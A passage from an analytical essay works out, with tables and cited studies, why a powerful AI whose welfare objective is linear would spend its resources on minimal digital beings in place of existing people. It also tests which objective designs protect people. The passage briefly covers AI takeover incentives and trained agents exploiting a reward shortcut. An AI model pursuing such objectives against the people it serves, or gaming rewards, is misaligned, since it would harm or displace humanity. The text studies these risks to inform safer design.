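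The calculation also lets the AI buy fractions of a being. If it can buy only whole ones, it faces the *knapsack problem*, which involves packing indivisible items of different values and weights into a bag with a weight limit. Starting with the items that have the highest ratio of value to weight isn't always best then, because it can leave part of the limit unused. *When the Greedy Solution Solves a Class of Knapsack Problems* gives conditions under which a rule of this kind is exactly right, and examines how large its error can be when it isn't.

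Resources left over from rounding don't help existing people much. Suppose the minimal being used 7 units of resource and had a value of 7. The budget would then support 142,857 of them, with one unit left over. In general, rounding down to a whole number of beings loses the AI less than the value of one being of the best kind, while including an existing person would lose it 990. So as long as the best kind of being has a value below 990, the leftover never makes it worth including an existing person.

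The result could differ if each being of the best kind needed a very large share of the budget. If one needed more than the whole budget, the AI couldn't make any. If each needed 600,000 units and was worth 900,000, the AI would make one and use the remaining 400,000 units for minimal beings.

### Jumps and small errors

Suppose the value of a minimal being falls gradually from 1. At 0.41, the whole budget still goes to a million minimal beings, with a total welfare of 410,000. At 0.39, they would produce only 390,000, so the AI makes 50,000 simulated minds instead and gets 400,000. The switch raises total welfare by less than 3% by the AI's measure, but it replaces every being in the old allocation.

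The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) gives a moral version of this in a paper on utilitarianism and world destruction. He imagines that someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings whose total well-being is greater, possibly only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, because any positive difference is enough, as it is for the AI.

A small error in one number can therefore change everything the AI buys, but only if two kinds are nearly tied for first place. Near ties at the top are likely, because an AI that designs its own beings could choose among countless slight variations. But existing people are behind by a factor of 100. If a person were really worth ten times the table's estimate, and a minimal being a tenth of its estimate, the two would tie at 0.1, and the budget would go to simulated minds at 0.4. So it's fairly easy to predict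 that existing people wouldn't get the budget, even though it may be very hard to predict which beings would.

A larger budget wouldn't lead the AI to keep people either. With a billion units instead of a million, it could keep all 1,000 existing people using a tenth of a percent of its budget. Total welfare would then be 999,010,000, compared with 1,000,000,000 if it made only minimal beings. An AI with a linear welfare term would make the billion minimal beings because it doesn't ignore small losses, even though most people would consider this one trivial.

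Lahiri defines a good's *choke price* as the price above which a buyer stops buying it, and shows that it doesn't depend on how rich the buyer is. In the example, the choke price of a minimal being is 2.5 units of resource, because simulated minds are the better buy above that price. The choke price of an existing person is 10 units, a hundredth of what a person uses.

The AI's designers might try to protect people by giving them extra weight. Multiplying A's value by 99 would raise it to 990 and save none of the 1,000 people, but multiplying it by 101 would save them all. Someone who raised the weight gradually would see no improvement up to 99, and might reasonably conclude that the weight made no difference.

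Excluding minimal beings from the welfare term wouldn't be enough either, because the budget would pass to the next kind in line.

| Kinds the welfare term counts | Kind that gets the budget | A's value must rise by more than a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | D: minimal beings | 100 |
| A, B and C | C: simulated minds | 40 |
| A and B | B: people in confinement | 4 |
| A only | A: existing people | – |

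Designers who spotted the problem with minimal beings and fixed it would still have two more to find.

### The sunk-cost objection

One might object that people already exist, while the AI would have to build its minimal beings from scratch. *If Anyone Builds It* considers this objection for a symmetry-loving AI, which might keep people as a ready-made source of symmetrical things, and replies that the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. That is true, but rearranging them also uses resources, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much symmetry the AI would gain for the resources used.

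Engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether to replace an old machine (the "defender") with a new one (the "challenger"). What the owner paid for the defender is a *sunk cost*, which no decision can recover, so it shouldn't affect the choice. According to *Replacement Analysis*, the owner should compare the cost of running the defender for one more year with the cost of the challenger over its whole life. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear Energy Economics and Policy Analysis* (2004) suggests imagining an outsider who owns neither machine and could buy either at its market price.

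Lecture slides from An-Najah National University give the example of replacing a pump. The old pump costs $2,000 a year to run, and keeping it means giving up the $700 it could be sold for, which is equivalent to another $156 a year. A new pump costs $1,100 a year to run and $3,400 to buy, or $757 a year when the purchase is spread over ten years at 18% interest. The new pump is therefore cheaper, at $1,857 a year compared with $2,156, even though the owner already has the old one.

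The same can happen on a much larger scale. Energy Innovation's *Coal Cost Crossover 3.0* found, using 2021 data, that all but one of 210 American coal plants cost more to run than new wind or solar power would cost to build and run.

Existing people are like the old pump in that creating them costs nothing more, but their upkeep recurs every year. To compare them with the alternatives, let v and c now stand for yearly amounts. If a replacement takes K units to create, u units a year to run, and lasts T years, its yearly cost is

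c = u + K/T

Suppose a minimal being takes 1,000 units to create and 0.9 units a year to run. If it lasts 10,000 years, creating it adds 0.1 units a year, so c is still 1. A simulated mind takes 10,000 units to create and 19 a year to run, while cheap confinement takes 10,000 units per person to set up and 199 a year to run. Over 10,000 years, these average 20 and 200 units a year, the same as before. An existing person living freely needs no setup and still uses 1,000 units a year.

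The next table shows welfare per unit of resource when whatever the AI builds lasts for different lengths of time.

| Years of use | A: existing people | B: confinement | C: simulated minds | D: minimal beings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.067 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0067 | 0.0079 | 0.0099 |

After a century of use, minimal beings produce about nine times as much welfare per unit of resource as existing people. But if the AI can use them for only ten years, existing people produce slightly more welfare per unit of resource than any other option and get the entire budget. So the objection is right in principle, and with these numbers existing people are safe if the AI plans no more than about a decade ahead.

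An AI might plan that way if it expected to lose control of its resources soon, or if it cared much less about later welfare than about present welfare. Discounting future welfare at 10% a year has nearly the same effect as a ten-year limit. Creating a minimal being that lasted forever would then count as using 100 units a year, and the budget would again go to existing people. At 5%, it would count as only 50 units a year, and the budget would go to minimal beings.

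Fast economic growth wouldn't protect people in the same way. If the AI could double its resources every year by investing them, it would have a good reason to put off both building minimal beings and using 1,000 units a year on a person. A patient AI with a linear welfare term would do best to wait and make far more minimal beings later.

People could also survive if their upkeep took nothing that the AI could use. NPTEL's *Equipment economics* explains that, in replacement analysis, keeping an old machine means giving up its current market value. A machine that nobody would buy has no market value to give up. Similarly, an AI that couldn't yet collect the sunlight falling on farmland would lose almost nothing by letting people live on the crops. The c of an existing person might then be below 10, in which case keeping people alive would produce the most welfare for the resources used. This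 protection would end once the AI could use the sunlight itself.

At that stage, people might offer to work in exchange for their upkeep. In MIRI's essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky argues that the economics of trade doesn't guarantee this would be enough. The theory of comparative advantage shows that a weaker party can still have something to offer a stronger one. But to justify leaving Earth its $77 worth of sunlight, people would have to use it to produce goods worth more to the AI than anything the AI could produce with it.

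## Estimating which beings give the most welfare per unit of resource

In the invented example, an existing person used 50 times the resources of a simulated human-like mind. With the computers of 2026, a person in a rich country might use about nine times as much energy as such a mind, or might use much less energy than the mind does. Most of the uncertainty is about how much computation a human-like mind needs, which depends partly on what would count as human-like under the AI's welfare term.

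### Watts per mind

Energy is the easiest resource to compare, since bodies and computers both run on it. A human body uses about 100 watts, the figure in *If Anyone Builds It*, and the brain uses about 20 of them. People also need energy for heating, transport and industry. Including these, humanity uses 20 terawatts, or 2,500 watts per person, and the average American accounts for around 9,000 watts.

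A computer's work is usually measured in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers. FLOP/s is how many of these a machine performs each second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. One is to estimate the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another is to start with the FLOP/s that artificial systems use to do roughly the job of one part, such as the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole brain. A third is to set an upper limit from physics. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

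Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a peak of 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt for Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. Two more years at that rate of improvement would bring leading chips to about 2.7 trillion in late 2026. But according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, processors take only about 40% of the power in an AI data center. Each watt the data center draws therefore supports about a trillion FLOP/s, so a mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use about 1,000 watts.

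That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, because Carlsmith's plausible range alone runs from 10 watts to 100 kilowatts. The power needed could be higher because chips rarely reach their peak speed on real work, and Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processors busy. But the most efficient way to do what a brain does may not resemble the brain's way, so even the low estimates could be too high. KAIROS in Toulouse, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks as the most energy-efficient supercomputer, achieves 73 billion FLOP/s per watt, so a mind would need about 14 kilowatts there. That figure is pessimistic because the ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, and neural networks work well with much less precise numbers.

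All of this is about matching a brain's performance, but copying its workings takes far more computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 for *brain emulation*, the simulation of a particular brain. They thought it would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to simulate the brain as a network of firing neurons, 10²² to include the detailed electrical behaviour of the cells, and 10²⁵ to include their chemistry.

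| Being | FLOP/s needed | Continuous power, 2026 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Human body | – | 100 W |
| Average person, all energy use | – | 2,500 W |
| American, all energy use | – | 9,000 W |
| Digital mind, low estimate | 10¹³ | 10 W |
| Digital mind, central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W |
| Digital mind, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 100,000 W |
| Emulation of firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1 million W |
| Emulation with electrical detail | 10²² | 10 billion W |

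An emulation that included the chemistry would use 10 terawatts, half of what humanity uses today, for a single mind.

So the case for replacing people with digital minds isn't strong on present hardware. The central estimate for a digital mind is 1,000 watts, which is a ninth of what an American uses but ten times what a body uses. However, the digital mind needs only about half as much sunlight as a person's diet. Crops typically store 1% or less of the sunlight that falls on them, so 100 watts of food takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. A solar panel that converts 20% of sunlight could run the digital mind on 5,000 watts of sunlight.

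An AI that could enclose the Sun would have more efficient hardware than the data centers of 2026. If hardware efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the power needed would fall by a factor of ten every seven years and a factor of a thousand in about twenty. The brain runs on 20 watts, so if it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine 50 times as efficient as today's is physically possible. Landauer's principle allows much greater efficiency. If each operation erased a thousand bits, which is only a guess, the minimum power for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be about 3 milliwatts, or three million times less than an American uses.

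Even on nearly perfect hardware, a detailed emulation running at 10²² FLOP/s would need at least 30 kilowatts, using the same guess of a thousand bits per operation. That is more than three times what an American uses. An AI could lower this by computing at very low temperatures or by avoiding erasure. Otherwise, if its welfare term counted simulated minds only at that level of detail, it would get more welfare per watt from existing people. The emulation of firing neurons would need only 3 watts at the same limit, so the choice between existing people and emulations could depend entirely on how much detail the welfare term requires.

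Epoch AI puts the capacity of the world's AI data centers in late 2025 at about 30 gigawatts, which could power at most 30 million minds at 1,000 watts each. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) nevertheless thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, and that computing power probably won't be what limits them. Data centers are growing, and Shiller counts any system that shows enough of certain traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and flexible intelligence, even if it doesn't match a brain.

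### Ways to get more welfare from less

Welfare per watt depends on a being's welfare as well as its power use. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and they list nine ways a digital mind could become one.

A computer can copy a mature mind as soon as it has the hardware, whereas a baby takes nine months to produce and many more years to bring up. Creating each digital being therefore takes few resources compared with running it. Whenever an AI found a slightly better design, it could also delete the existing minds and run new ones in their place, using few extra resources.

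Digital minds would probably also need fewer resources to live than humans do. They don't age or catch diseases, and a virtual house takes much less energy than a real one. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that supports one person for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120. If the person is an American using 9,000 watts, each digital mind has to run on 75 watts. The 40% trend would reach that level around 2034.

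A linear welfare term gives an AI no reason to prefer fast digital minds. Computers run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. But a mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much hardware, so it gives the AI no more welfare for its resources than two minds at ordinary speed. Near the limits of the technology, the resources needed grow faster than the speed gained. Speed does help a particular individual benefit from great wealth, so existing people could use it if they were uploaded and the AI cared about them in particular.

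For an AI that measures welfare by pleasure, the more important possibility is to change how often and how strongly a mind feels it. Human pleasures fade through boredom, tolerance and satiety because they evolved to make people reproduce. An engineered mind could lack those limits and might also feel pleasure more intensely than people ever do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or sexual encounter could improve them nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure, and the human maximum may be a poor guide to how much pleasure is possible.

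In a 2012 blog post, Shulman argued that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. Knutsson summarizes the argument as being about how many units of pleasure, or "hedons", one could produce per joule. Knutsson accepts that beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans can, but treats the claim about energy efficiency separately. That claim is harder to assess because counting hedons per joule requires a scale on which a certain amount of pleasure offsets a certain amount of pain, and measuring energy can't provide that scale. For the AI, the scale would be part of its welfare term.

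The AI will prefer digital minds to people if a digital mind's pleasure takes less energy than a person's, whether or not pleasure and pain are symmetrical. Symmetry matters if the welfare term has the wrong sign, because an AI that mistook suffering for welfare could produce suffering as efficiently as pleasure if the two were symmetrical.

Other AIs might measure welfare by how far beings get what they want, and could make beings that are very easily satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom's examples include a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and one that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. Some philosophers would exclude such preferences as unreasonable, as they do a man's obsession with counting blades of grass. A designer could avoid most such exclusions by making minds that want love, knowledge and achievement, and get them in virtual reality.

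Making preferences stronger is less straightforward. In standard decision theory, multiplying an agent's utilities by a million doesn't change its choices, so its behaviour can't show that it wants things a million times as much as another agent does. Comparing the strength of their preferences requires a further rule. Some proposed rules give every agent equal weight, but then a digital thermostat might count for as much as a person. An AI that used such a rule would use its whole budget to make thermostats, or something even simpler.

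According to *objective list* theories, a life goes well if it contains things like knowledge, friendship and achievement, whatever the person feels about them. Digital minds could do well here too, with better knowledge than any human and more or longer-lasting friendships. It is less clear whether this makes them efficient, because a mind that pursues ever more intricate projects might also need a lot of computation. The last item on Shulman and Bostrom's list is the size of the mind, which affects both its welfare and the resources it needs.

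Shulman and Bostrom argue that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one works. Some routes may be irrelevant to a particular AI, because its welfare term reflects one account of welfare or one mixture of accounts. For example, strong preferences add nothing to a term that measures only pleasure. But the fact that digital minds need fewer resources to live matters on almost every account, provided that the AI counts digital minds at all.

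### Why the best life isn't barely worth living

A budget spent on the most efficient beings need not produce miserable ones. So far, each kind of being had a fixed resource use c and a fixed value v, but an AI could also choose how well to supply each being. Let s be the cost of bare subsistence, at which a life has zero welfare, and suppose that a being with c units of resource has welfare ln(c/s). A budget of m supports m/c beings, so total welfare is

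m × ln(c/s) / c

The slope of ln(c/s)/c is (1 − ln(c/s))/c². It is positive at first and reaches zero when ln(c/s) = 1, where c is about 2.72 times s. The table uses a budget of 1,000 times s.

| Resources per being | Number of beings | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1s | 909 | 0.10 | 87 |
| 2s | 500 | 0.69 | 347 |
| 2.72s | 368 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 10s | 100 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 100s | 10 | 4.61 | 46 |

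At 1.1s, the AI supports the most beings but gets less than a quarter of the welfare its budget could produce, because most of each being's share only keeps its welfare at zero. The philosopher Derek Parfit worried that adding up welfare would favor a huge population of lives barely worth living over a smaller, flourishing one. That can happen when populations can be any size, but an AI with a fixed budget and this welfare function wouldn't choose such lives.

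The economics of optimum population has studied the same problem for humans. James Meade, writing in the 1950s, asked how many people a country should have if the aim is the greatest total welfare. One more person adds a whole life's welfare, u(c). But supporting that person takes c units of resource away from the others, who lose c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit. If resources are fixed, the best population is the one at which these are equal:

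u(c) = c × u′(c)

With u(c) = ln(c/s), the right-hand side is 1, which gives 2.72s again. In Meade's model, people also work, so each person's net use of resources is what they consume minus what they add to production. This makes a larger population worthwhile, with less for each person. If an AI did everything better than people, they would add almost nothing to production, and the fixed-resource version would apply.

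Partha Dasgupta examined how far above subsistence the best standard of living is. The answer depends on how quickly welfare levels off as resources increase. If welfare is 1 − s/c, where c is the resources each being gets and s is the subsistence level, the best choice is c = 2s, which gives each being half of the maximum welfare. If welfare is 1 − (s/c)², the best choice is only c = 1.73s, but each being has two-thirds of the maximum. A being's resources can therefore be close to subsistence while its welfare is well above zero.

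Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson studied the fixed-resource problem and considered rules that count a new life only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some *critical level*. If that level is 1 in the logarithmic example, the best supply per being rises from 2.72s to 7.39s, so the AI makes fewer beings with better lives.

These results show how much to give each being of a given kind. The choice between kinds depends much more on s, the resources a being needs to subsist. At the best supply, welfare per unit of resource is 0.37/s, so halving s doubles it, and each being still has a welfare of 1. With the critical level, welfare per unit is 0.14/s, which also doubles. An AI that moved resources from people living at 100s to people living at 2.72s would get eight times as much welfare from those resources. If it found beings whose s was a millionth of a person's, it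 would get a million times as much.

This assumes that a being with 2.72 times the resources it needs to subsist is as well off as a person with 2.72 times what they need. But a mind that needs only a millionth of the resources a person does might well have a much smaller capacity for welfare.

### The size of the mind

Suppose a being's capacity for welfare is proportional to sᵖ, where s is its size, measured by the resources it needs to subsist. At the best supply, its welfare is proportional to sᵖ and its resource use to s, so its welfare per unit of resource is proportional to s^(p−1). If p is below 1, welfare grows more slowly than resource use, so smaller beings are more efficient. Larger beings are more efficient if p is above 1, and size makes no difference if p is exactly 1.

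The table gives welfare per unit of resource compared with a human-sized mind of the same design.

| p | Mind 1,000 times smaller | Mind 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 32 |

A p of 0.9 is hardly different from 1 over the range of human brains, but it would lead an AI that can choose any size of mind to spend the whole budget on copies of the smallest mind that counts. With a p of 1.1, the AI would build the largest mind it could, and perhaps only one.

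Shulman and Bostrom describe both cases and note that it would be a coincidence if the most efficient size were human size. That would require either a threshold near the human level or a kink at human size, below which welfare grows faster than resource use and above which it grows more slowly. They think such a peak would be less surprising if the concept of well-being were anchored in human experience. An AI that learned what welfare is from human examples might have such a concept, and could assign full welfare to a human-sized mind, very little to a much simpler one, and no extra welfare to a much larger one.

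Even if brains of human size gave the most welfare per unit of resource, existing people could still lose out to other beings, because the human brain might not be the best design of that size. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as conscious as people with perfect eyesight. An AI could leave that part out and use the resources for something that adds more welfare.

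For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts in early 2025 what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Caviola and Saad used "super-beneficiaries" for beings with a large total capacity for welfare, whereas Shulman and Bostrom use it for beings that get more welfare from the same resources. A mind with a hundredth of a person's welfare that used a ten-thousandth of the resources would be a super-beneficiary only in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, so the low estimates aren't necessarily evidence against super-beneficiaries of that kind.

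One of the experts' reasons for doubt supports the case for the minimal being. Some thought that welfare grows less than proportionally with computing power (p below 1), because extra processing might bring finer distinctions and more sophisticated behaviour without much more joy or suffering. Others expected developers to prefer many simple, inexpensive systems to a few enormous ones.

No one has measured p, and it may vary with size. Shiller's method of scoring digital minds illustrates how a rule could favor larger ones. It gives a system 1, 2 or 3 points for each of five traits, including goals, personality and intelligence, and squares the total because the traits are taken to reinforce one another. Totals range from 5 to 15, so after squaring, the simplest system counts for a ninth as much as the fullest. The score measures how strongly a system seems to deserve moral consideration,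 rather than its welfare. If an AI used it as the value v, though, the simplest system would give more value per unit of resource than the fullest whenever it needed less than a ninth of the resources, and it would probably need far less.

If smaller minds always produce more welfare per unit of resource, the AI would choose the smallest being that its welfare term counts. That being could be very small. Shulman and Bostrom cite Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, who found in 2007 that many theories of consciousness, when stated precisely enough to program, seem to apply to extremely small systems. An AI that took such a theory literally might count a tiny program as conscious. Its welfare term might still require a human-like memory or personality, in which case the smallest qualifying being would need resources for those too.

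### Would minimal beings have any welfare?

The phrase "minimal human-like beings" combines several claims with different support. The beings would be minimal if p is below 1, or if small beings have some other advantage that outweighs the effect of size, but p is unknown. They would live somewhat above bare subsistence because of how welfare rises with resources in the examples. The claim that they would need less energy than people is an estimate. It is plausible for future hardware if the AI accepts minds that merely perform like ours, and doubtful if the AI requires detailed emulations. "Human-like" describes what the AI's welfare term counts. For the purpose of predicting the AI's choice, the claim that the beings have welfare also describes only what that term counts, and whether they would really have any is a separate question.

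Many researchers think a computer could have subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median respondent gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience already existed, 25% that they would by 2034, and 70% by 2100. The median chance that they would never exist was 10%, but the mean was 29%, so many respondents must have put it much higher than 10%. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median expert gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find the subject important or digital minds plausible.

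We can learn little about minimal beings from either result. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI system would have any experience, but not how simple such a system could be. Caviola and Saad told their experts to consider only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, to avoid disagreements about large populations of minds with a little welfare each. But an AI with p below 1 would create such populations. Some experts commented that a large share of artificial welfare might be in minds below the cut-off.

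Caviola and Saad also asked whether a computer could have welfare without having any experiences, for example because it had preferences or goals. The median estimate was 10% and the average 20%, though many respondents said they hadn't thought about the question, and some found it unintelligible. The question matters because preferences are probably much easier to build than experiences. An AI that counted satisfied preferences would build vast numbers of simple systems that want a button pressed, and most of these experts would say that such systems probably have no welfare.

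Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious, but they don't rule out artificial consciousness in general. They recommend developing networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Shiller similarly thinks current AI systems deserve moral consideration only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. There is no accepted test for consciousness, and Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, describe their model as a first attempt to assess the evidence systematically. If Hoel and Aguirre are right, an AI that wanted real experiences would need a different kind of machine, and the 1,000-watt estimate might not apply to it.

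An AI could be as uncertain as we are about which beings have real experiences. If its welfare term counts only real experiences, a linear AI multiplies the value of each being by the probability that it has them. If it gives the 1,000-watt mind a 10% chance, that mind's ninefold advantage over an American falls to 0.9, so the American provides slightly more expected welfare per unit of resource. With hardware a thousand times more energy-efficient, the mind's advantage would still be 900.

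The probability of feeling anything would presumably be lower for simpler minds, which counts against the smallest ones. If a mind a thousand times smaller were also a thousand times less likely to feel anything, it would give less expected welfare per unit of resource than the larger mind for any p above zero. An AI with these doubts might therefore choose fairly large, complicated minds, even if it thought that small minds would be more efficient provided they felt anything. But if its welfare term counted behaviour or preferences, these doubts wouldn't affect its choice, and it could spend the whole welfare budget on beings that feel nothing.

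## Checking which changes to the welfare term alter the result

In the invented example, a linear welfare term led the AI to spend its whole welfare budget on minimal beings. Some obvious remedies don't change that allocation. Others save between seven and all 1,000 of the existing people.

The table below shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time. The budget is still 1,000,000 units of resource, and the four options are also the same. An existing person living freely (A) has a value of 10 and uses 1,000 units, a person in low-resource confinement (B) has a value of 8 and uses 200, a simulated mind (C) has a value of 8 and uses 20, and a minimal being (D) has a value of 1 and uses 1.

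| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Logarithm of total welfare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Cap of 500,000 on total welfare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Square root of each kind's welfare | 7 | 138 | 13,793 | 689,655 |
| Logarithm of each kind's welfare | 250 | 1,250 | 12,500 | 250,000 |
| Equal numbers of every kind | 819 | 819 | 819 | 819 |
| Floor of 500 existing people living freely | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |
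| Ban on harming existing people | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only named individuals count | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steeply rising costs for B, C and D | 775 | 30 | 390 | 990 |

### Curves and caps on the total

As with the AI whose two goals were both logarithmic, putting a logarithm around total welfare (W) can change the size of the welfare budget but not what the AI buys with it. The same is true of √W, W³ and any other function that always rises with W.

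A cap makes the welfare term flat above some level. A cap of 2,000,000 doesn't change the result, because the budget can't produce that much welfare. With a cap of 500,000, the AI makes 500,000 minimal beings and has half the budget left for its other goals. Existing people might be included only if the AI had no other use for the leftover resources. It would then be indifferent among all the affordable ways of reaching the cap, some of which include as many as 505 existing people.

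Lowering the cap doesn't help. If it were 10,000, the 1,000 existing people could reach it by themselves, but only with the whole budget, while 10,000 minimal beings could reach it with 1%.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers identify an AI's unintended wishes that are easy to grant, such as a wish for high scores, and grant them as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. The AI would then have less to gain from seizing power. A capped welfare term is also easy to satisfy, and this might protect people for a while, because if their welfare already exceeds the cap, the term gives the AI no reason to take resources from anyone.

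But Redwood Research doesn't expect this approach to work on AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, and an AI with its own resources could satisfy a capped welfare term without people. According to the essay, once an AI has satisfied its modest wishes, any ambitious ones will determine what it does, as in the example, where everything above the cap goes to digits of pi.

An AI could also aim for a range instead of a maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that try to bring an expected total into a target interval. A target of 9,000 to 11,000 units of welfare would allow 1,000 people living freely, but also 10,000 minimal beings. The method can handle several criteria, so a designer could also require at least a 99% chance that each existing person stays alive and free. That would protect people by setting a floor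 for each person, which has little to do with limiting the total.

The welfare term could also have a smooth upper bound. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that their utility from wealth w is close to 1 − e^(−αw), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. With α = 0.01 and w in dollars, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe, so people could pay it not to rebel. If the welfare term were 1 − e^(−0.01W), raising total welfare W from 10,000 to 1,000,000 would add less than 10⁻⁴³ to the AI's utility.

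An AI that followed the function exactly would still make the minimal beings for that gain. In practice, almost any other preference would outweigh the gain. The AI might save all the existing people if it had a slight separate fondness for them, or use the resources to pursue a slight interest in pi.

Replacing total welfare W with a curved function such as ln(W) does change the allocation when the AI is unsure whether some beings have welfare. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that no digital being has any welfare, but has no such doubt about people. With a linear term, it still makes only minimal digital beings, since they yield 0.9 units of expected welfare per unit of resource, more than people do. With ln(W), zero total welfare would be infinitely bad, so the AI hedges by spending 10.4% of the budget on 521 people in confinement. People living freely get nothing, because hedging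 with them would take more resources.

Forethought warns against combining this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization. An AI that cared only about welfare and was very averse to bad outcomes might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a hellish future. The paper recommends that rules, laws and human instructions constrain any concern such an AI has for welfare.

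Some evidence also suggests that a bound can fail in training even when the best policy is harmless. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned one reward for finishing and another for relieving artificial "needs" that built up over time. The second reward was capped at 0.75 per attempt, and on all 200 sampled layouts, agents could earn more than that by finishing. But when they had an action that reset their needs directly, agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

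The best policy was to press reset once or twice and then finish, but the agents never learned it and kept acting almost at random. Penalizing each press by 0.1 got them doing the task again in every run. Because these agents learned so little, we can't infer much from the experiment about what a capable AI would choose. But it does show that a designer can't rely only on a proof about the best policy.

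### Diminishing returns for each kind of being

The result changes once the curve applies to each kind of being separately. If the welfare term is

√W_A + √W_B + √W_C + √W_D

where W_A is the total welfare of existing people living freely, and so on, the AI always spends something on every kind. It divides the budget in proportion to v/c. For existing people that ratio is 0.01 out of a total of 1.45, so they get 0.7% of the budget, enough for 7 people.

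With logarithms, v/c no longer affects the split, and each kind gets a quarter of the budget, which supports 250 existing people. Square roots and logarithms belong to a family in which each kind contributes W^ρ/ρ, with the logarithm at ρ = 0. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use the same family to decide whose preferences should get a limited supply of human labels when developers train a model. They set ρ to 1 to maximize the average and to −5 to favor people whom the model represents badly.

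| ρ | Share of the budget for existing people | Number supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0 (logarithm) | 25% | 250 |
| −1 | 57% | 569 |
| −5 | 72% | 723 |
| Limit as ρ falls | 78% | 778 |

A little curvature barely helps people, and no amount of it saves them all. Even in the limit, the AI equalizes the total welfare of the four kinds, so it still has to spend part of its budget on the other three.

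To use this remedy, a designer would have to list the kinds, and that list affects the result more than the shape of the curve does. If an AI with a logarithmic term for each kind recognized a hundred kinds instead of four, existing people would get 1% of the budget, enough for 10 of them. An AI that designs its own beings could easily create the other 96 kinds. Grouping kinds together is just as risky. If A and B formed one category called "biological humans", that category would get a third of the budget, and the AI would spend it on 1,667 people in confinement.

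The curve also has to be steep near zero. With the seemingly minor adjustment to ln(10,000 + W) for each kind, existing people get nothing, because the first unit spent on them adds less utility than the last unit spent on anyone else.

Strict complements remove the need to choose a steepness. If the welfare term counts only complete sets with one being of each kind, each set uses 1,221 units and the AI makes 819 sets. A designer would do better to leave out B and C and count minimal beings only up to the total welfare of existing people. The AI would then support 990 existing people and about 9,900 minimal beings.

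With complements, any missing part makes the rest worthless. If simulated minds turned out to be impossible, a term that required one in every set would always be zero, and the AI would have no reason to support anybody.

### Why diminishing returns for each individual aren't enough

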